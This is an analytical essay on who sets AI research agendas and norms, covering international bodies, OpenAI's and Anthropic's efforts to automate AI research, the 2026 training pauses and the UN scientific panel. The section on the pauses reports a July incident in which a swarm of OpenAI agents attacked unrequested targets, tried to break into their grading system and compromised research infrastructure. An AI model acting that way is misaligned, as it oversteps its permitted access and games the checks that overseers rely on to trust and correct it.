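# International organisations and frontier AI companies: who sets research agendas and norms

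## What it means to set a research agenda or a norm, and who takes part

A small number of companies, called frontier AI developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. International organisations such as the United Nations and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries) write principles for AI, review the science for governments and bring states together to negotiate, but they do not train such models themselves.

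Roughly, companies decide what research happens and international organisations try to settle how everyone should behave, but these roles overlap. Companies write rules for themselves and press others for the rules they want, and some governments would like a say in the research. In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue that during the burst of AI diplomacy in autumn 2023, talk of model risks and pre-release testing crowded out the more basic question of who decides when, where and how companies build these systems, and who stands to gain or lose.

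### What companies control, and what a research agenda is

Training a competitive model takes a great deal of computing power, good data and skilled staff. According to reframe[Tech], a German project on technology and the common good, all three are concentrated in a few firms and jurisdictions, which leaves public bodies less able to evaluate models independently or reproduce results. The companies also have the revenue and investors to pay for the work, and they hold unpublished experimental results. They decide when to release a model, in what form and to whom, so outside researchers often need their permission to study it closely.

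A research agenda here means the set of questions that receive people, money and compute, as distinct from a published list of priorities. Suppose forty governments endorse a list with interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model) at the top. In the same year, the largest developer assigns ten researchers to interpretability and three hundred to making its models better programmers. Programming would then top the research agenda despite the governments' list. The list might still change the agenda indirectly by helping to direct money, for example if a national funding agency pays for interpretability research.

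A company's research agenda is hard to study because companies seldom publish how they divide staff and compute between projects. They publish papers and announce goals, but an outsider has to infer the agenda from hiring, spending and products.

### What intergovernmental bodies control

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or standing process whose members are states. Its members agree on its mandate, which is the task they give it. Its membership may be very wide, as in the UN, which has 193 member states. It can bring together governments that would not otherwise meet. Its texts can also become law, since a treaty binds the states that ratify it and a parliament can turn a non-binding text into domestic legislation.

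International organisations do not automatically set research agendas or norms. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 states and the European Union launched in 2020. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the partnership's later troubles to the dominance of those two countries, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate. It had grown to 29 members by 2024, when it became more closely tied to the OECD.

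China has since sponsored a more formal organisation. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, a year after China first proposed it (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Russia, Brazil and Indonesia are among the founders. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. However, the agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing.

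Several other actors are easy to confuse with these bodies. The European Union is supranational, meaning its member states have given it the power to make law that applies directly to companies in its market, as it did with the AI Act. The G7 and the G20 are regular meetings of governments, with no founding treaty or permanent staff, and the country chairing each has a large say in what it discusses. AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks, belong to national governments even when they cooperate across borders.

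The host of each AI summit picks its themes. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in 2024, France in Paris in February 2025 and India in New Delhi in February 2026. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The British government wanted to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, and the Swiss have chosen AI as a driver of prosperity alongside its safe and trustworthy use.

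| Actor | Who belongs to it | What it can require of a company |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 193 states | Nothing directly; states carry its texts into national law |
| OECD | 38 states | Nothing directly; its AI principles are a recommendation |
| Council of Europe (a human rights organisation, separate from the EU) | 46 European states | Nothing directly; its AI convention binds states that ratify it |
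| WAICO | 29 founding states | Nothing in its stated aims, which concern cooperation between states |
| European Union | 27 states | Compliance with binding law, on pain of fines |
| G7 and G20 | Governments of large economies | Nothing; they can offer voluntary codes |
| AI summits | Governments that the host invites, with companies and others attending | Nothing; companies may sign pledges |
| AI safety or security institutes | One national government each | Whatever national law allows; much testing rests on agreement with the developer |

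### Norms, soft law and legitimacy

A norm is a shared expectation of how actors ought to behave, whether or not a law enforces it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define it as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The "ought" separates a norm from a habit. Most developers may buy chips from the same supplier, but this is only a habit if nobody reproaches a developer that buys elsewhere. A norm of testing exists if rivals, officials and the press all demand an explanation when a developer releases a powerful model without testing it for dangerous capabilities.

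Norms are easier to trace than research agendas because people who depart from them tend to give excuses. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the American government, which explained why it had to keep using land mines in Korea. It would not have needed to explain itself if it had not recognised an emerging norm against them. Finnemore and Sikkink also insist on distinguishing the existence of a norm from changes in behaviour, since otherwise nobody could ask whether the norm had any effect.

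Most international texts on AI are soft law: principles, codes and declarations that states or companies endorse without being legally bound. Governments like soft law because they can agree on it faster, give up less sovereignty, and revise it as the technology develops in ways nobody can predict. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* gives two examples from finance that count against the worry that such texts have no effect. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, issues standards that were voluntary on paper, yet a country that ignored them faced blacklisting in financial markets. National regulators enforced the capital requirements of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. In both cases somebody outside the body could penalise non-compliance, and it is far from clear who would do that for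 a declaration on frontier AI.

Legitimacy is the accepted right to decide. It may rest on who took part in a decision or on how well the decision works. Guterres appealed to participation at the Shanghai conference that followed the WAICO signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI, "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." A developer would more naturally appeal to results and argue that the people who build the models know best how to make them safe. An organisation can be strong on one ground and weak on the other. A text backed by 193 governments may be too vague to guide an engineer, and a company's detailed safety policy may never have had the consent of anyone outside the company.

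### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the life of a norm: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Emergence depends on what they call norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about proper conduct who set out to persuade governments. Their example is Henry Dunant, the Genevan banker who campaigned for the protection of the wounded in war and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and that organisation affects the norms that result. At the World Bank, for instance, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. International organisations can sometimes use their resources as leverage over weak states, but they mostly have to persuade powerful ones.

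Once enough states have adopted a norm, a cascade may begin, in which others follow because they want international approval, want to belong, or want to be well thought of. Adoption then speeds up, as it did with women's suffrage. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Many norms never reach the last stage, internalisation, in which people stop debating the norm and comply almost without thinking. When internalisation does happen, it is often largely through professional training.

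The tipping point between a norm's emergence and its cascade seems to depend on how many states have adopted it and which ones. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that cascades rarely start before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. They add that some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support for a ban counted for more than that of a country that produced none.

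The summits look different under each condition. A third of the UN's membership is about 64 states. Natorski counts 28 participants behind the Bletchley declaration and more than 60 countries behind the Paris statement, so Paris came close to that threshold. But Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris, and most of the leading developers are in the United States. The United States also stayed out of the land mine treaty, and that norm cascaded anyway. However, a ban on mines does most of its good wherever other countries observe it, while a norm for frontier training would miss much of the relevant conduct if American companies ignored it. Signing a summit statement also commits a state to much less than adopting women's suffrage does, so the number of signatories probably overstates how close both summits came to establishing a norm.

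The model is also difficult to apply to AI because it deals with states, while the conduct in question here is mostly that of companies. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for exceptions in a note on environmental campaigners who lobbied polluting firms directly, and campaigners could do the same with AI developers. Companies can also be norm entrepreneurs themselves. Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2025), in *Strategising imaginaries*, analysed documents that companies in China, Germany and the United States issued between 2017 and 2023, and found firms using ideas such as "Responsible AI" and "Trustworthy AI" to shape how people think about governing the technology. Chapman (2026), in *Tech corporations and global governance of AI*, notes that the largest firms bring great economic power and expertise to making global rules in which they have a considerable stake.

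Later scholars have also doubted that norms become as settled as the third stage implies. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, calls the model a powerful heuristic but finds its account of internalisation problematic, because actors go on contesting norms that seemed secure. Deitelhoff (2013) reports similar unease with the idea that norms develop in only one direction, and notes that contestation can strengthen a norm as well as weaken it. For AI, the three stages are best used to describe where a norm stands at a given moment, because a developer may adopt a safety practice one year and drop it the next.

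### Six questions about any agenda or norm

Natorski follows international AI texts from agenda-setting through negotiation to implementation, and finds that governments make the final decisions throughout, while companies, academics and campaigners are mostly heard at the consultation stage. His evidence, which runs to mid-2025, supports this well, but he studies frameworks that governments set up, so we would expect governments to control them. McNeil, in a set of slides on technology companies inside international organisations, lists recent studies that reach more worrying conclusions, including one in which Google spreads industry-friendly norms through multilateral platforms. A company can supply the vocabulary of a text without having a vote on it. The following questions are meant to identify this kind of influence as well as formal authority.

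1. **Who raised the matter?** The G7 took up AI in 2016 because Japan, then in the chair, put it before a meeting of ministers. Italy and Canada kept it on the agenda in the next two years.

2. **Who supplied the money and the knowledge?** They often come from different places. The Swiss government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on the Geneva summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), but much of what delegates will want to know about the newest models is known first to the companies that trained them.

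3. **Who wrote the text?** The people who attend a conference may have had little to do with its conclusions. More than 2,000 delegates came to the first summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, and by Natorski's account the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint statement before they arrived.

4. **Who was absent?** Some actors receive no invitation, some decline it, and some attend and then refuse to sign. Occasionally nobody outside can tell. Around 40 states took part in workshops under China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, and Natorski found no official list of them.

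5. **Who can enforce it, and who can revoke it?** A company can usually rewrite its own safety policy whenever it likes. A state that wants to leave a treaty has to go through a formal withdrawal, and repealing a statute takes a vote in parliament. A summit declaration needs no repeal, because the next host can simply choose another subject.

6. **What changed in company behaviour?** This is the hardest to answer. A company may adopt a rule that it was already following, or keep the wording of a rule while applying it less strictly. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes a way to check: collect the successive versions of developers' safety policies, code whether each revision tightens or loosens them, and set the results beside accidents and moves by competitors. The paper would add the accounts of researchers who left the companies between 2024 and 2026, several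 of whom describe standards slipping as one release after another passed without visible harm. People who resign in protest are hardly a random sample of staff, so their testimony carries most weight where the dated documents show the same drift.

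## The companies' programme to automate AI research

Several frontier AI developers are trying to build systems that can do AI research, including writing code, running experiments, monitoring the training of new models and eventually deciding what to try next. If a model could design and train its own successor without human involvement, and the successor could do the same, the result would be recursive self-improvement (RSI). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it has achieved this. Both already use their models to speed up their own research, and neither needed anyone's permission to make automating that research a priority.

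### OpenAI's two targets

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set two deadlines: September 2026 for an AI assistant that could work like a research intern, and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target, based on its own measurements. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

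Much of its evidence concerns how heavily staff use coding agents, which are models that write and run software with little supervision. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek points out that this shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total also includes time agents spend on failed experiments.

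OpenAI used an AI classifier to review the tasks that researchers had given to agents, grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that, between March and October, the rate at which agents succeeded on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

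These figures fit the definition poorly. A month after OpenAI declared the target met, agents working alone were still failing at about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, and the definition refers to much longer tasks of a few days. OpenAI can still defend its claim because the definition allows for human direction and gives no success rate. However, a system that only occasionally finished a multi-day task with help would then also count as an intern. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by saying in 2025 how often the system had to succeed and how much help it could have.

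OpenAI acknowledges other limits. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar bottleneck at Anthropic, where code now arrives faster than people can review it. Progress at OpenAI is also uneven, with agents succeeding unaided at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

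Most research ideas still seem to come from people. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. So for now OpenAI's staff set the research agenda and use agents to carry it out faster, although one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

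### Anthropic's index, and an outside check

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". It estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index's weakness is that Anthropic's own models did the rating. A model may overrate work that resembles its own, or mistake a confident progress report for evidence of leadership. These errors could inflate the estimates without affecting the trend, but they would exaggerate the trend too if later versions of Claude wrote more persuasive reports. Having human raters check a sample without knowing who led the work would address most of this problem.

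Anthropic's earlier evidence had similar problems. Its February risk report relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, replied in May that the survey showed little because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially well before full automation.

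Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team reviewed benchmark scores for Anthropic's released and unreleased models, along with data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the programme at any company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the assessment's main finding, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure of improvement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

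*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives some reasons for caution about the estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Many of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers, unlike much research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

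Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. People are bad at this kind of estimate, but both numbers could be roughly right. Suppose that half of the time it takes to produce a better model is staff work, and the other half is waiting for experiments and training runs to finish. If staff work becomes 12 times faster and the waiting does not change, the whole process takes 54% as long, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is an example of Amdahl's law, in which the part of a process that does not speed up limits the overall gain. However, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the present ratio may not last.

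Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, but the redactions let the company decide what the public may know about how fast it is moving. In January, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, had complained in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on the subject depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases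 from companies. METR's report is an improvement on that, but Anthropic still agreed to it voluntarily and could redact it.

Anthropic has thresholds for automated research that are supposed to prompt extra precautions. An outside assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further and read the evidence as showing that they had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

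### Why the companies could choose this alone

The first reason is money. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of agent computing a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using $23,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year for the median researcher and nearly $6 million for one at the 90th percentile, excluding the cost of training new models. These are list prices, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower, but a university working the same way would pay list price. Public laboratories are one proposed way to give others the means to do such research.

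Money alone would not give academics access to the best tools, which are not for sale. The acceleration that METR measured came from internal models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. An academic who wanted to study the most advanced automated AI research would have to ask the company for access or work there.

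Automating AI research also suits the companies commercially, because the coding agents that speed up their research are similar to the products they sell to other software developers. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, was making 2.6 million public contributions a week on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. A company that improves its coding agents therefore gains both revenue and faster research. Many other research questions, such as how to interpret a model's internal workings or detect deceptive behaviour, have no such obvious source of revenue. This difference probably does more than the companies' published arguments to explain why automated research gets so much effort.

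OpenAI argues that automating research could help safety, because an automated researcher could also work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. That could be right, but a tool that speeds up all research equally will leave safety as far behind as it was, so the benefit depends on how the company divides its effort. The November report has some encouraging evidence on this. The working time that OpenAI's researchers documented on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth picked up after a serious incident in July, which suggests that accidents can change a company's research agenda faster than outside advice does.

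The companies did not need any public authority to agree to this. OpenAI says that the law should require developers to track and report their progress towards RSI, and it reports voluntarily in the meantime. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warned governments that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel, which the UN set up, has no say in what a company trains next.

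### The pauses of 2026

The July incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that graded their performance. OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

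On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that over the following week the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had accounted for roughly a quarter of the computing power in question, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

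The data covers only one week and one kind of training, so it supports limited conclusions, but it is rare evidence of how a company's research agenda responds to a constraint. When OpenAI restricted its most capable model, researchers found other uses for the computing power. That may well have been safer, since the substitute models were presumably less dangerous. But the restriction did not much reduce the organisation's overall research activity, and anyone who designs a slowdown will have to specify what should happen to the computing power it frees.

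Anthropic's main restrictions came in November and did not follow an incident, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* give the details, and the table compares them with OpenAI's.

| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | What could continue |
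|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Some other research, under stronger controls |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work with Astra outside high-security environments | No end date given | Training and experiments on other models |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | Research with existing models |
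| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it is better at spotting misuse | Training and internal research |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier-advancing model to improve future ones | 14 days after training | Safety research, and all work with older models |

A pause in public releases matters least for the automation of research, because the models that sped up Anthropic's work were unreleased. Elon Musk, whose company also trains frontier models, said in September that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If developers raced on internally and released less, their progress would be harder for everyone else to monitor. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of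 one frontier model, a delay that bears more directly on its research.

The 14-day wait is aimed at self-improvement, and critics have found it far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and the real delay would be shorter because Anthropic would keep using the previous model for research during each wait.

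Anthropic, however, finished training its recent internal models only a month or two apart. If each of them counted as advancing the frontier, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for about a quarter to a half of its time as the newest. The company has chosen a much weaker measure than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends to Congress. With models arriving this quickly, a successor would often be ready before the longer wait was over.

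### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

In July 2026 employees of several frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatories. They write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They add that society may need to buy time but lacks the tools to deliberately slow development across the whole frontier. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

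The request is modest, since the signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet and name no international organisation. The letter is unusual because of who signed it. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and Amodei. They are among the people who decide what frontier AI research happens, and they were asking a government to make it possible to do less of it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

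In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned swarm could do. He argues that talk of a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks current models are far more useful to study, and that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

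Under his plan, developers would first give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that an employee has. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, perhaps with help from governments on competition law, which can forbid rivals from coordinating. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

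*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is more specific than the first part. It calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and the overall pace of the frontier. To control that overall pace, Diario TI reports, Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety than cap computing power. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he proposes no values for them. OpenAI's figures from August give this choice some support, since they suggest that restricting one class of model shifts computing power elsewhere without reducing it. But the approach depends heavily on tests that can establish whether a model is safe enough, and nobody has shown that such tests exist for models much more capable than today's.

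Some critics distrust the proposal because of who is making it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a small AI company, objects in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei says little about controlling the officials who would hold the off switch, and that such rules let the largest developers write the terms and keep later entrants out. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier companies, which weakens the second objection, but they could still discourage a newcomer from becoming one.

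### How much choice competition leaves

The letter says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone falls behind and changes little, so they all continue at a speed that many of their own staff think dangerous. Amodei says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On that basis he calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial".

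Among rivals, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, so its managers now answer to public shareholders as well. The share price dipped below its starting level within weeks.

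Governments have done little to relieve the pressure. Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. If both governments keep seeing AI as a contest, a company that slows down cannot expect either to restrain its rivals.

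Competition explains why none of the companies stops, but not why OpenAI announced dates in 2025 for automating research, a step that could only encourage its rivals to hurry. OpenAI also writes that the benefits of automated research do not by themselves justify pursuing rapid recursive self-improvement, which suggests that the decision is still open. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, has replied to the companies that the race is a choice.

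Competition can also push standards up. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take an interest in the practice. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators looks like an example. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the evaluators have received the same access as employees. He also complains that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead on safety.

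Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant country and company joined it. Amodei says a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns competition. If he would not want even a universal pause, competition is not what keeps Anthropic from pausing, and better tools for coordination would not lead it to stop. Amodei may have good grounds for that position, but he would have to defend it as his own choice.

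Events in 2026 suggest that developers have at least some room to delay. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer and still released a flagship model in September. Anthropic has put off a training run by six weeks without an incident that required it, though it is too early to know how much the delay will hurt the company. These delays are tiny compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The claim that competition leaves no choice therefore seems too strong for delays of weeks but fairly plausible for delays of years, and no company has tested the range in between. Anthropic could test it by adopting the 60-day wait that it wants Congress to impose on everyone. Its choice of 14 days may reflect how long it can wait on its own or merely how long it is willing to wait, and the company holds most of the data needed to tell which.

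## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN has tried to give governments an assessment of AI that does not come from the companies. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, created two bodies in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who review AI research and report on it every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings and the rules they might want.

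### How the panel came about

The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that advised the UN Secretary-General, proposed the panel. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that the group spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the global debate and concluded that the debate needed a common factual basis. In September 2024 governments agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, but put off deciding the details. The Spanish and Costa Rican ambassadors to the UN then led the negotiations, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

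Successive drafts show some of what the states bargained over. The opening paragraph of the second revision (UN General Assembly, 2025) did not mention geography, while the General Assembly's draft of 17 July promised "balanced geographic representation". Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the version of 24 June limited the resolution to non-military AI. The final text kept that limit, so the panel cannot assess autonomous weapons, or the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. These are serious omissions for a body meant to inform governments about the dangers of AI. They may also have made agreement easier, since the Assembly adopted the text, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote.

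Choosing the members was more contentious. Guterres, the Secretary-General, recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, who the Inquirer reports had been reviewed by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. According to the UN's record of the meeting, the Assembly appointed all 40 for three years in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states cast no vote.

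The American delegate complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, and added, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The first complaint is reasonable, and the UN could answer it by publishing how the reviewers ranked the candidates. The second applies poorly to the panel, which has no authority over any government or company. American officials may have had in mind rules that other states could later base on the panel's findings. Ukraine was concerned more narrowly about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle's *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*.

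The margin was large, but American opposition matters more to the panel's prospects than one vote in 193 normally would, because so many of the leading developers are in the United States.

### What the panel may do

The panel's main task is to assess and summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI once a year. The UN General Assembly requires the summary to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the panel presents it to the Global Dialogue. Between annual reports, the panel may issue thematic briefs on subjects it chooses, and up to twice a year it gives an update on its work and hears feedback, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

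None of this involves running experiments, awarding research grants or making rules. For example, the panel can tell governments that developers design most of their own safety tests, but it is not supposed to tell governments to pass a law requiring independent tests.

The panel has interpreted the restriction loosely. Its July report describes a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists as a "promising option", and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. These passages do not tell any particular government what to do, but many readers will take them as advice.

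The panel also names unanswered research questions, including whether productivity gains on individual tasks add up across an economy and how much AI increases the danger of engineered pandemics. However, it has no money to fund research on them.

### Compared with the climate and biodiversity panels

Governments had two obvious models for the panel: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares both with the AI panel in detail. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the bargaining well but was also a party to it.

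| | Climate (IPCC) | Biodiversity (IPBES) | AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of an assessment cycle | Six to seven years | Three years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Governments' part in the reports | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve summaries | The same | No approval of findings |
| Who decides the rules of procedure | A plenary of all member states | A plenary of all member states | The resolution left this open |
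| Time for scrutiny of drafts | Long | Long | Short, with less scrutiny for briefs |

The AI panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting on 3 March. A six-year assessment finishing on the same day would have begun in 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and would have been planned around a different technology. However, long cycles give outside specialists time to find mistakes. The AI panel partly makes up for its shorter review time by calling the report preliminary and promising to revise it, with a first comprehensive report due in 2027.

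Because governments don't approve the AI panel's text, its experts can publish stronger conclusions, but governments can also ignore them more easily. Suppose the panel wants to write that nobody should trust a developer's own safety tests. If governments had to approve the summary, as they do for the climate panel, an American delegation could hold out for a weaker sentence, but if it approved that sentence, it would find it hard to disown later. The panel also states that its report does not represent the views of the UN.

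AI changes within months, so I would rather have a prompt warning than wait for governments to approve one. Oweke notes that government approval has become increasingly difficult even for the climate panel. But without it, the AI panel needs some other way to win governments' agreement, and that is a lot to expect of the Global Dialogue.

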